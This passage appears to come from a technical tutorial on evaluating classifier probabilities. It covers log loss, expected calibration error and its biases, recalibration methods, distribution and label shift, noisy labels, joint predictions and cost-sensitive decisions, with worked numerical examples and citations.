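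Log loss doesn't always carry more information than accuracy. If two networks always give their predicted class the same fixed probability and spread the rest evenly over the other classes, the difference between their losses on any case is a fixed multiple of the difference in correctness. Telling the networks apart then takes the same number of cases with either score.

Log loss can even be noisier than accuracy. Suppose one network is wrong on 20% of cases and another on 18%, with both wrong on 14%. Correct answers have a loss near zero, while each network's wrong answers have a loss of 2 or 14, independently and with equal probability. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 2,000 cases using accuracy and 6,100 using log loss, because most of the variation in the losses is unrelated to which network is better. Very overconfident networks can behave like this. Comparing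 them after temperature scaling usually helps, since a higher temperature shrinks the largest losses the most.

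## Measuring calibration alongside log loss

Log loss and accuracy together may not show what is wrong with a model. Model 3 from the earlier example was calibrated and separated easy cases from hard ones. Multiplying its logits by 2.7 leaves its accuracy at 75% but raises its log loss from 0.568 to 0.736. Model 2, which gives its top class a probability of 0.75 every time, has the same accuracy and log loss as this altered Model 3. Temperature scaling would bring the altered Model 3 back to 0.568 but would not improve Model 2, which needs a better network.

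*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* has a similar example with simulated data. An overconfident classifier, an underconfident one and a calibrated one on a harder problem all had the same log loss. Telling such models apart requires measuring calibration separately.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. It groups cases into bins by confidence (the probability of the top class) and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

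Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin m holds $n_m$ of the N cases, with average confidence $\text{conf}_m$ and accuracy $\text{acc}_m$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here is an example with 1,000 cases and three occupied bins.

| Bin | Cases | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
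|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.021 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.065, so the model's confidence is off by 6.5 percentage points on average. This is easier to interpret than a log loss, which is probably why ECE is so popular.

### Where ECE goes wrong

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies two errors in any binned estimate of calibration error. Sampling noise raises the estimate by creating spurious gaps, while binning can lower it by hiding real ones.

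Noise raises ECE because the formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. In a bin of n cases from a calibrated model with accuracy a, the expected gap is about $\sqrt{2a(1-a)/(\pi n)}$. With 500 cases in 15 equally full bins and all confidences close to 0.8, the expected ECE is about 0.055, although the true calibration error is zero. It falls to about 0.032 with 5 bins, and to about 0.012 with 10,000 cases in 15 bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that the squared version of ECE has the same kind of bias, which becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

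The bias is smaller for badly calibrated models, because their real gaps between confidence and accuracy are large enough that noise rarely changes the sign. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) computed the ECE of the language model DeepSeek-8B on random subsets of one dataset. The average ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 cases to 0.240 with 500. Noise therefore distorts comparisons most when the models are well calibrated, where the differences are smallest.

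ECE can miss gaps between confidence and accuracy when a bin mixes overconfident and underconfident cases. If half the cases in a bin have a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.95, and the other half have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, both averages are 0.90 and the bin adds nothing to ECE. Narrower bins would reveal the problem but add noise. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses one compromise, ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

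No choice of bins fixes the other weakness of ECE, that a useless model can score perfectly. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, included a model that always reports the class frequencies. On CIFAR-10 it had an ECE of 0.000, an accuracy of 10% and a log loss of 2.303. A ResNet that was 93.6% accurate had an ECE of 0.100 and a log loss of 0.355. (Their version of ECE bins the whole forecast, so the numbers aren't comparable with the usual ones.)

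Reporting accuracy alongside ECE exposes the flaw in that model, but not in a slightly more sophisticated one. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) kept a network's top class for every image but replaced its confidence with the network's average accuracy on a calibration set. They split the remaining probability evenly among the other classes. The table compares this trick with real corrections for a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, using 10,000 images for fitting and 40,000 for testing.

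| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 85.1% | 9.4% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 5.1% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 4.5% | infinite | 0.241 |
| Constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.2% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The trick beats every real method when judged by accuracy and ECE, but its log loss is more than twice that of the uncorrected network because each mistake now has a loss of 8.8. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy and measures like ECE. They want every new paper on calibration to include a proper score, though they don't dispute the findings of the papers they list.

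They also warn against scoring only the confidence, as though the task were to predict whether the top class is correct. Suppose a model for 1,000 classes always assigns a probability slightly above 0.001 to a wrong class and spreads the rest almost evenly. Its confidence is nearly perfectly calibrated, because the top class is never correct and the confidence is only about 0.001. The log loss of that confidence is about 0.001, while the model's log loss on the actual classes is 6.9.

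### Top-class, class-wise and full-vector calibration

ECE as usually computed checks only the top class. There are two stricter standards, and the log loss depends on the strictest.

| Kind | What must match |
|---|---|
| Top-class | Among cases with confidence v, the top class is correct a fraction v of the time |
| Class-wise | For each class k, among cases where class k received probability v, a fraction v belong to class k |
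| Full-vector | Among cases with the same complete forecast, every class occurs as often as forecast |

The two-class model from the section on correcting miscalibration is overconfident about one class and underconfident about the other, but it passes the top-class check. Its confidence is always 0.9 and its overall accuracy is 90%, so its ECE is zero. A class-wise check shows a gap of 8 percentage points for each class.

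A model can also pass the class-wise check and fail the full-vector one. Suppose a model always gives its three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in some order, using all six orders equally often. When it forecasts A 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, the true frequencies are A 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1. When it forecasts A 0.6, C 0.3 and B 0.1, the true frequencies are A 0.5, C 0.4 and B 0.1. If the same pattern holds after rotating the classes (A to B, B to C, C to A), the errors cancel within each class. The model then passes both weaker checks, even though its calibration error in log loss is 0.025.

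Full-vector calibration is the hardest to measure. If each class's probability is divided into intervals, the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of classes, and most bins are soon empty. Chidambaram and Ge show that top-class calibration error, measured with the two-class version of the KL divergence, is never larger than the full-vector error. A large top-class error therefore shows that the full vector is miscalibrated, but a small one is only weak evidence that it is calibrated.

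### Estimating the two parts of the loss

Recalibration can measure full-vector calibration without bins. The drop in log loss after a good correction estimates the calibration error, and the remaining loss estimates the refinement error. With cross-validation on the held-out cases, every case counts towards the loss before and after correction, and each correction is scored only on cases that were not used to fit it.

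*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* calls the drop "calibration loss" and recommends reporting it as a share of the original loss. Among the CIFAR-100 networks in the earlier table, that share was 30% for ResNet-110 after temperature scaling but only 0.5% for LeNet-5.

The drop is a lower bound on the true calibration error, at least on average. If $\hat g$ is the fitted correction and the minimum is over all possible corrections g,

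$$L(\text{raw}) - L(\hat g) \;\le\; L(\text{raw}) - \min_g L(g) = \text{calibration error}$$

The estimate is too low by the amount of miscalibration that the correction fails to remove. A narrow family of corrections may remove none of it. For example, no temperature improves the two-class model above, so temperature scaling gives an estimate of zero, although the true calibration error is 0.040. A small drop in log loss can therefore mean either that the model is well calibrated or that the correction is poor. Fitting and scoring the correction on the same cases removes the guarantee that the estimate is a lower bound, because the correction can then fit noise in the labels.

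Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measured how loose the bound is. To get classifiers with a known true calibration error, they took the predictions of real tabular models, learned a realistic map from forecasts to class frequencies, and drew new labels from that map. For two-class models and the absolute gap that ECE targets, most estimators fitted on the evaluation cases, a group that includes binned ECE, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. Held-out estimators did so in 13% to 34%.

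But the held-out estimates were often far too low. For models with three or more classes, temperature scaling and structured matrix scaling typically recovered only 4% to 14% of the squared calibration error, which is the calibration part of the Brier score. The paper's own method, which adds a set of decision trees to temperature scaling, recovered about 30%. The study didn't test log loss, but the same problem applies because, with any fixed proper score, the estimate is exact only if the correction recovers the true frequencies. Many of the two-class models were also nearly calibrated, and small errors are the hardest to recover.

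It is safer to write "temperature scaling removes 0.09 of log loss" than "the calibration error is 0.09". A second, more flexible correction shows whether recalibration can remove more. If both are scored on held-out cases, the larger drop is usually closer to the true calibration error.

### Isotonic regression and kernel estimators

Isotonic regression is a flexible correction for two-class problems because it assumes only that the frequency should never fall as the forecast rises. The algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and merges neighbours whenever the observed frequency falls. If five sorted cases have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it merges the second and third and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The data determine the groups, so nobody has to choose the number of bins. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, use isotonic regression to split the Brier score into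 its parts without bins.

The corrected forecasts in the example include exact zeros and ones, and log loss is infinite whenever a class given zero probability occurs. Histogram binning can also produce exact zeros and ones, which is how both methods got an infinite log loss on ImageNet in the table above. Anyone who uses either method should mix in a little of the uniform forecast or judge the result by the Brier score.

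With more than two classes, isotonic regression is usually fitted to each class separately, and the results are divided by their total so that the probabilities sum to one. Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, note that this has done worse than simple parametric methods. Their isotonic methods account for the division during fitting, and improved log loss and ECE on text and image datasets. In the CalArena benchmark, Berta and colleagues found that smooth corrections generally beat binning.

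Kernel estimators replace bins with a weighted average. They estimate the class frequencies for a forecast by averaging the labels of all the other cases, giving more weight to those with similar forecasts. The bandwidth sets how quickly the weight falls as the forecasts become less similar. If the bandwidth is too small, the estimate depends too heavily on a few labels, and the noise looks like miscalibration.

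Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, show that the standard way of choosing the bandwidth involves this mistake. Their new method sets the bandwidth so that the estimated calibration and refinement errors add up to the observed loss. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the average error in the class-wise estimate was 0.048 with the standard bandwidth, 0.014 with 15 equal-width bins and 0.006 with the new bandwidth. The comparison favours the new method because the reference values came from applying that same method to a larger pool of images. For full-vector calibration, kernel estimators get worse as the number of classes grows, and the researchers left ImageNet out of that test.

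### A correction that improved calibration and ruined the forecasts

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) illustrates the risk of judging a correction by calibration error alone. In 2022, Gupta and Ramdas used a class-wise version of ECE to compare corrections for image classifiers. Histogram binning did best when they skipped the final step of making the probabilities sum to one, and they called this one of their most striking findings. They did not report accuracy or a proper score.

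Resin reanalysed their saved predictions. The seven classifiers were a ResNet-50, a ResNet-110 and a WideResNet, each trained once with the Brier score and once with focal loss (a variant of log loss that gives less weight to easy cases), and a DenseNet-121 trained only with focal loss. The six corrections were histogram binning, isotonic regression and a smoothed isotonic regression, each with and without normalising the probabilities to sum to one.

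Resin split the Brier score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Discrimination is the Brier counterpart of what earlier sections called sharpness, so higher is better. The figures below are averages over the seven classifiers on CIFAR-10. He averages the Brier score over the ten classes and multiplies by 100, so an uncorrected score of 0.781 here is 0.078 under the summed definition used earlier.

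| Correction | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.063 | 8.282 | 95.1% |
| Histogram binning | 1.832 | 0.009 | 7.177 | 89.0% |
| Histogram binning, normalised | 1.237 | 0.070 | 7.833 | 89.0% |
| Isotonic | 0.779 | 0.027 | 8.248 | 95.0% |
| Isotonic, normalised | 0.770 | 0.047 | 8.277 | 95.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic | 0.769 | 0.051 | 8.282 | 95.0% |
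| Smoothed isotonic, normalised | 0.764 | 0.047 | 8.283 | 95.0% |

Histogram binning without normalisation cut miscalibration by 86%, more than any other method. It also more than doubled both the Brier score and the number of errors. The damage was worse on CIFAR-100, where miscalibration fell from 0.039 to 0.003, but the Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865 and accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%.

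The improvement in calibration depends on how calibration is defined. The table measures class-wise calibration, by which unnormalised histogram binning looked seven times better calibrated than the original networks. When Resin measured full-vector calibration instead, the same method looked ten times worse, with a miscalibration of 0.604 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.059 without correction.

Plain isotonic regression without normalisation makes the same trade-off to a lesser degree. It had the second-lowest miscalibration but loses some discrimination because it gives many different forecasts the same value. Smoothing draws straight lines between the midpoints of the merged groups, so different forecasts keep different values. With normalisation, smoothed isotonic regression had the lowest Brier score on both datasets.

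The advantage of smoothed isotonic regression is small, at about 2% of the Brier score, and accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The study did not include temperature scaling, so it doesn't show that smoothed isotonic regression is the best correction for these networks. The case against judging by calibration error alone is much stronger, because histogram binning did so much harm on both datasets.

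### Whether calibration needs its own score

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic argue that log loss and the Brier score are of limited use for measuring calibration, because a complex model can get a low loss through high accuracy while being poorly calibrated. They say calibration is crucial in high-risk settings, so it needs its own measure. They propose one that uses kernels to compare the forecasts with the class frequencies, and that depends less than ECE on how often a model makes each forecast.

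In 1,000 trials on random samples of 500 CIFAR-10 images, their measure ranked four models correctly 700 times, taking the order on all 10,000 test images as correct. An older kernel measure ranked them incorrectly nearly half the time. One of the four models always predicts the class frequencies, so it should be easy to place. Ranking models by calibration on a few hundred cases is therefore risky, even with a measure designed for the purpose.

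*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* argues instead that calibration metrics should have no role in judging a finished system. They are useful during development for deciding whether to add a correction. But a somewhat miscalibrated model that separates the classes well can support better decisions than a calibrated one that doesn't.

Both papers are right about the questions they address. Raw log loss is a poor measure of calibration, and a low value doesn't show that a model's 90% confident predictions are correct 90% of the time. But a user choosing between two models wants better forecasts, and calibration is only part of forecast quality. The user should therefore choose by log loss and use the drop after recalibration to guide what to fix. Chidambaram and Ge similarly recommend choosing the proper score first and then measuring calibration error in the same units, which for log loss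 means the KL divergence. ECE doesn't fit this approach because it uses the absolute gap, which is not the calibration error of any proper score.

### What to report

- The log loss on the test set, with its 95% interval and the number of cases.
- The accuracy on the same cases.
- The log loss after recalibration, with the name of the correction and the data used to fit it. If the released system includes the correction, this is the main score.
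- A calibration plot that also shows how many cases lie at each confidence. Chidambaram and Ge call leaving this out a common pitfall, because a large gap hardly matters at a confidence the model almost never reports. If ECE appears as well, give the number and type of bins.

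## What a good validation log loss does not show

A low validation log loss is evidence that a network gives good probabilities for the recorded labels of cases like those in the validation set. People need separate evidence for other conclusions they often draw from it, for example that the network will work on other data or lead to the best decisions.

### Data from a different source

Honest probabilities minimize expected log loss only over the population from which the validation cases were drawn, and errors on inputs that are rare in that population barely affect the score. Suppose night scenes make up 1% of the validation photographs. One network has a log loss of 0.30 on day scenes and 2.00 on night scenes, and a second has 0.35 on day scenes and 0.90 on night scenes. The first has the better validation log loss, 0.317 against 0.356. If night scenes make up 30% of the photographs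 in deployment, the second has the better log loss there, 0.515 against 0.810.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how well methods for estimating uncertainty still work on changed data. It tested image networks on 80 distorted versions of each test set (16 kinds of distortion at five strengths), and a network that predicts clicks on adverts on data from the Criteo dataset with some input categories replaced by random ones. The table gives the median log loss over the changed versions.

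| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 | 2.912 | 0.788 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.871 | 2.837 | 0.829 |
| Dropout, averaged over random passes | 0.771 | 3.046 | 0.577 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.653 | 2.446 | 0.552 |

On the original Criteo data, the single network's log loss was about 0.5. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so always forecasting a 25% chance of a click would score 0.562. On the changed data, the single network did far worse than this baseline, and temperature scaling fitted on the original data made its log loss even worse. The ensemble did best on all three datasets, but on the changed Criteo data it only just beat the baseline.

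More recent networks have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images, training only a final linear layer for each task. Simulated cloud at the third of five strengths cut average accuracy from 84% to 34%. The networks' ranking by ECE on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under that cloud (rank correlation 0.07). A correlation across 16 networks is imprecise, but the rankings also diverged under sensor noise and motion blur.

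Low confidence was not a reliable sign of error. Discarding the 10% least confident forecasts improved accuracy on clear images, but the improvement shrank to nothing as the distortion got stronger. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images lowered log loss on cloudy images but did not correct the expected calibration error (ECE).

Calibration can improve when the data change. Hekler and colleagues found that on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for newer image networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for older ones. The newer networks were underconfident to begin with, and the change in data raised their confidence relative to their accuracy.

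The best remedy is to label some cases from the new setting and compute their log loss separately. If no such cases exist yet, realistic distortions of the validation inputs are a useful substitute. Developers can also monitor whether incoming inputs resemble the training data. Lehmann and colleagues suggest doing this with the network's internal features instead of its confidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on representing uncertainty, proposes modelling inputs and labels together, using the identity

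$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

Log loss evaluates only the first factor. The second measures how likely the input itself is.

### When a class becomes rare

Suppose developers validate a disease detector on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. It estimates a 90% risk of disease for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and a 10% risk for everyone else. The detector is calibrated on these data, and its log loss is 0.325.

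A clinic then uses the network on a population in which only 5% are sick. If the sick and healthy people each resemble their counterparts in the validation set, each group receives the same mix of forecasts as before. The log loss is still 0.325, accuracy 90%, and ECE zero. But out of every 1,000 people, 45 sick and 95 healthy ones now get the 90% forecast of disease, so only 32% of the people who get it are sick. Forecasting 5% for everyone would give a lower log loss of 0.199.

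Bayes' rule gives the correction. If $f_k$ is the frequency of class k in the validation data and $f'_k$ its frequency in use, the new probabilities are

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k \, f'_k / f_k}{\sum_j p_j \, f'_j / f_j}$$

For the higher forecast, the weights are 0.9 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.09 for sick and 0.1 × 0.95/0.5 = 0.19 for healthy, so the risk falls from 90% to 0.09/0.28, or 32%. The lower forecast falls from 10% to 0.6%. The log loss drops to 0.119, so using the old frequencies had added 0.206.

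The same correction adds $\ln(f'_k / f_k)$ to each logit. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) credits this adjustment to Menon and colleagues and notes that ordinary recalibration methods don't adapt to changed frequencies by themselves. In this example, the best temperature is still 1, so temperature scaling changes nothing.

Developers can often estimate the new class frequencies without labels. In the clinic, 14% of people get the high forecast. If 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people get that forecast, and a share s of everyone in the clinic is sick, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.14, which gives s = 5%. Overconfident probabilities need correcting before the reweighting, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes, because they would still be wrong after applying Bayes' rule.

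All of this assumes that only the class frequencies changed. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) consider this assumption reasonable when the disease produces the symptoms and only its prevalence differs between populations. The assumption fails if the clinic sees milder cases than the validation set contained. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) describes a check based on AUC, the chance that a random sick person gets a higher forecast than a random healthy one. AUC can't change if only the frequencies did, so a clear change rules the assumption out, though an unchanged AUC doesn't prove it. For loan defaults, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats changed frequencies as one possible cause of miscalibration to test against others.

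### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Log loss measures how well a network predicts the recorded labels, which may not be the true classes. If a label is wrong, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.999999 can have a loss of 13.8 on that example. This is more than its total loss on eleven correctly labeled examples that it misclassifies while giving the true class a probability of 0.3.

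When some validation labels are wrong, a network that gives the true class a higher probability can have a worse log loss. Suppose 2% of the labels in a two-class validation set are wrong at random, and two networks both identify the true class every time. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.999999 and has a log loss of 0.276. The second gives it 0.98 and has a log loss of 0.098, the lowest possible with these labels. Fitting a temperature on this set would turn the first network's forecasts into the second's, which are calibrated to the noisy labels but underconfident about the true class.

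Some inputs have no single clear label. If 60% of annotators call a blurred photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog, and the recorded label is one annotator's answer, the lowest expected loss is the entropy of (0.6, 0.4), which is 0.673 rather than zero.

When annotators disagree, datasets often record only the majority answer. Suppose 60% of annotators label an image "cat" and the other 40% label it "dog". If the dataset records only "cat", a forecast of 0.99 for cat and 0.01 for dog has a loss of 0.010, while a forecast that matches the annotators' split has a loss of 0.511. When the loss is averaged over all the annotators' answers, the matching forecast has the lower loss, 0.673 compared with 1.848.

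Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected the data needed to do this. They gathered 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, in a dataset called CIFAR10H. The log loss against these answers is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_{nk} \ln p_{nk}$$

where $h_{nk}$ is the share of annotators who chose class k for image n. Subtracting the average entropy of the annotators' answers leaves the KL divergence. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) uses this version of log loss as its main measure on the same images and reports the KL divergence beside it.

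The annotators' disagreement contains useful information. Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on either the full distribution of annotators' answers for each image or the usual single label, then tested them on other images with single labels. Training on the distributions cut average log loss from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on a set of images less similar to the training data, while accuracy rose by only one and two percentage points, respectively. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that networks trained on majority labels lost much of the visible match between the images that were hard for them and the images people were unsure about.

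Annotators' answers are still an imperfect reference. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and a sample of 51 answers has a 36% chance of missing an answer that 2% of people would give. When collecting several answers for every case is too expensive, developers can collect them only for the cases with the largest losses, to learn whether those losses come from real errors, wrong labels or ambiguity. They should report this as a diagnosis, because a log loss computed only on selected cases isn't an estimate for the whole population.

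### Ignorance and chance

A forecast of 50% can mean that the outcome is random or that the forecaster lacks information. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which, and heads and tails are equally likely. The right forecast for a single flip is 50% for both coins, with an expected log loss of 0.693.

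The coins differ in their forecasts for two flips together.

| | Two heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coin that always lands the same way | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The difference matters to someone who wants as many heads as possible in ten flips. Flipping only the fair coin gives five on average. A better plan is to flip the other coin first, keep flipping it if it lands heads, and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. This gives ten heads half the time and an average of 4.5 the other half, for an overall average of 7.25.

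Osband and colleagues therefore propose scoring joint predictions, which give one probability to a whole set of labels for several inputs. The joint log loss for $\tau$ inputs is

$$-\ln p(y_1, \dots, y_\tau \mid x_1, \dots, x_\tau)$$

If a coin always lands the same way but the forecaster does not know which, the correct joint forecast for ten flips has a loss of 0.693, because only two sequences are possible. Treating the flips as independent gives a loss of 6.93. Multiplying an ordinary network's probabilities across inputs makes the same independence assumption. An ensemble can do better if developers multiply the probabilities within each member before averaging across members. If the members disagree, seeing one label then changes the forecast for the others.

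The researchers tested this on randomly generated two-class problems with known true probabilities. The table shows how much the log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows those probabilities, for single inputs and for sets of ten.

| | Accuracy | Excess loss, one input | Excess loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
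| Ensemble with random prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling of network weights | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Random prior functions are fixed random networks added to the members of an ensemble so that the members disagree where training data are scarce. Adding them left the single-input loss almost unchanged but cut the ten-input loss by a quarter. The ordinary ensemble barely improved on one network. In a task that involved repeatedly choosing between options with unknown payoffs, performance correlated with the joint loss but not significantly with the single-input loss.

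These are small artificial problems with two-dimensional inputs, and the researchers tuned every method partly on joint loss. Two later papers, *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) and *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), found similar single-input predictions and different joint ones, but they used the same testbed. The theoretical case is stronger, since *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) shows that accurate single-input predictions aren't enough for good choices in several problems where decisions depend on one another. For a single decision about a single case, joint predictions add nothing, and ordinary log loss evaluates the relevant probabilities.

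Ignorance and chance are also hard to separate in language models. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) splits total uncertainty into the entropy of the model's own output distribution and its average KL divergence from other plausible models. The second part represents ignorance, and estimating it requires a distribution over models. This takes so much computation for large networks that most work measures only the entropy. Even the entropy may include uncertainty from missing information, because the irreducible loss depends on which inputs are available.

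### The quality of Bayesian inference

A Bayesian model's posterior is the distribution over its parameters after it has learned from the training data. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers approximate it and often compare approximations by test log-likelihood, the negative of log loss. Deshpande and colleagues give examples in which the approximation with the higher log-likelihood is the less accurate one.

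In one experiment, a straight line was fitted to 100 points under the assumption of constant noise, although the noise varied. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability, which is clear evidence of a positive relationship. Deliberately widening an accurate approximation moved it away from the exact posterior but improved its log-likelihood, because its forecasts covered more of the data. The version with the best log-likelihood put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, so a researcher who chose it would no longer conclude there was a relationship.

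An inaccurate approximation can have a better log-likelihood than the exact posterior even when the model has the correct form. This happened for some approximations in another example, which had only ten training points. Log-likelihood measures how close the forecasts are to the process that generated the data, and the exact posterior's forecasts can be far from that process when data are scarce.

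In classification, a poor approximation of the exact Bayesian posterior can have a lower log loss than the posterior itself. Suppose a fair coin lands heads three times in three flips, and the prior treats every probability of heads as equally likely. The exact posterior forecasts heads with probability 0.8, which gives an expected log loss of 0.916 on future flips. An approximation that ignores the flips and returns the prior would forecast heads with probability 0.5, for a log loss of 0.693. It approximates the posterior poorly, but its forecast happens to be right for this coin. Averaged over coins drawn from the prior, the exact posterior would have the lower loss, but a test set usually comes from a single data distribution, like flips of one coin.

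Deshpande and colleagues compared two regression models on 395,000 test points. The model with the better log-likelihood (−1.389 against −1.420) had the worse root mean squared error (1.025 against 1.000). It described the shape of the noise correctly but got the average slightly wrong, while the other model got the average right but the shape wrong. This example doesn't carry over directly to classification, because a class forecast has no separate noise shape. The nearest equivalent of squared error for classes is the Brier score, which can also disagree with log loss.

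Researchers can check a posterior approximation on simple models whose exact posterior is known, or compare it with a long run of a trusted sampling method. They can also use simulation-based calibration, which draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and checks whether the resulting posterior intervals contain the original parameters as often as they should. If the goal is only to forecast labels, log loss remains a suitable score however crude the approximation is.

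### Decisions with unequal costs

Log loss combines the losses from decisions at every probability threshold, but a user may care about only one. Suppose 1,000 patients fall into four groups, for which two models predict the following risks of a disease.

| Patients | True risk | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| 300 | 14% | 8% | 14% |
| 200 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 200 | 90% | 90% | 60% |

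Both models are calibrated. Model C separates the high-risk groups, and Model D separates the low-risk ones. A doctor treats everyone whose forecast risk exceeds a threshold. The right threshold is 10% if a missed case is nine times as harmful as a needless treatment, and 50% if the two are equally harmful. The table measures harm in units of one needless treatment.

| | Log loss | Total cost, 10% threshold | Total cost, 50% threshold |
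|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.354 | 592 | 128 |
| Model D | 0.420 | 472 | 208 |

Model C has the lower log loss and leads to less harm from treatment decisions at the 50% threshold. At the 10% threshold, it leads to 25% more harm than Model D, because the doctor leaves the group with a 14% risk untreated and misses 42 cases there. Recalibration can't help, since Model C gives the same forecast to both low-risk groups.

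A user with one known threshold should compare models by the consequences of their decisions at that threshold. Flores and colleagues point out that such a user doesn't need accurate probabilities everywhere, only forecasts that fall on the same side of the threshold as the true risk. A model that always outputs 1% or 99% could meet this condition and still have a very high log loss.

When the threshold is uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging costs over a plausible range instead of a single point. For log loss, one way to do this is to integrate only over thresholds from a to b, using the same weights as before. A sick patient with forecast p then adds

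$$\int_{\max(p,\,a)}^{b} \frac{1}{t}\,dt = \ln \frac{b}{\max(p, a)}$$

if p is below b, and nothing otherwise. A healthy patient with forecast p above a adds $\ln\frac{1-a}{1-\min(p,\,b)}$, and nothing otherwise. Over thresholds from 5% to 20%, Model D scores 0.076 and Model C 0.089, so the restricted score favours the model that is cheaper at 10%.

With more than two classes, a single threshold no longer describes the decision. Developers need a penalty for each combination of action and true class. For each case, they choose the action with the lowest expected penalty under the model's probabilities. They then compare models by their average penalty on held-out data.
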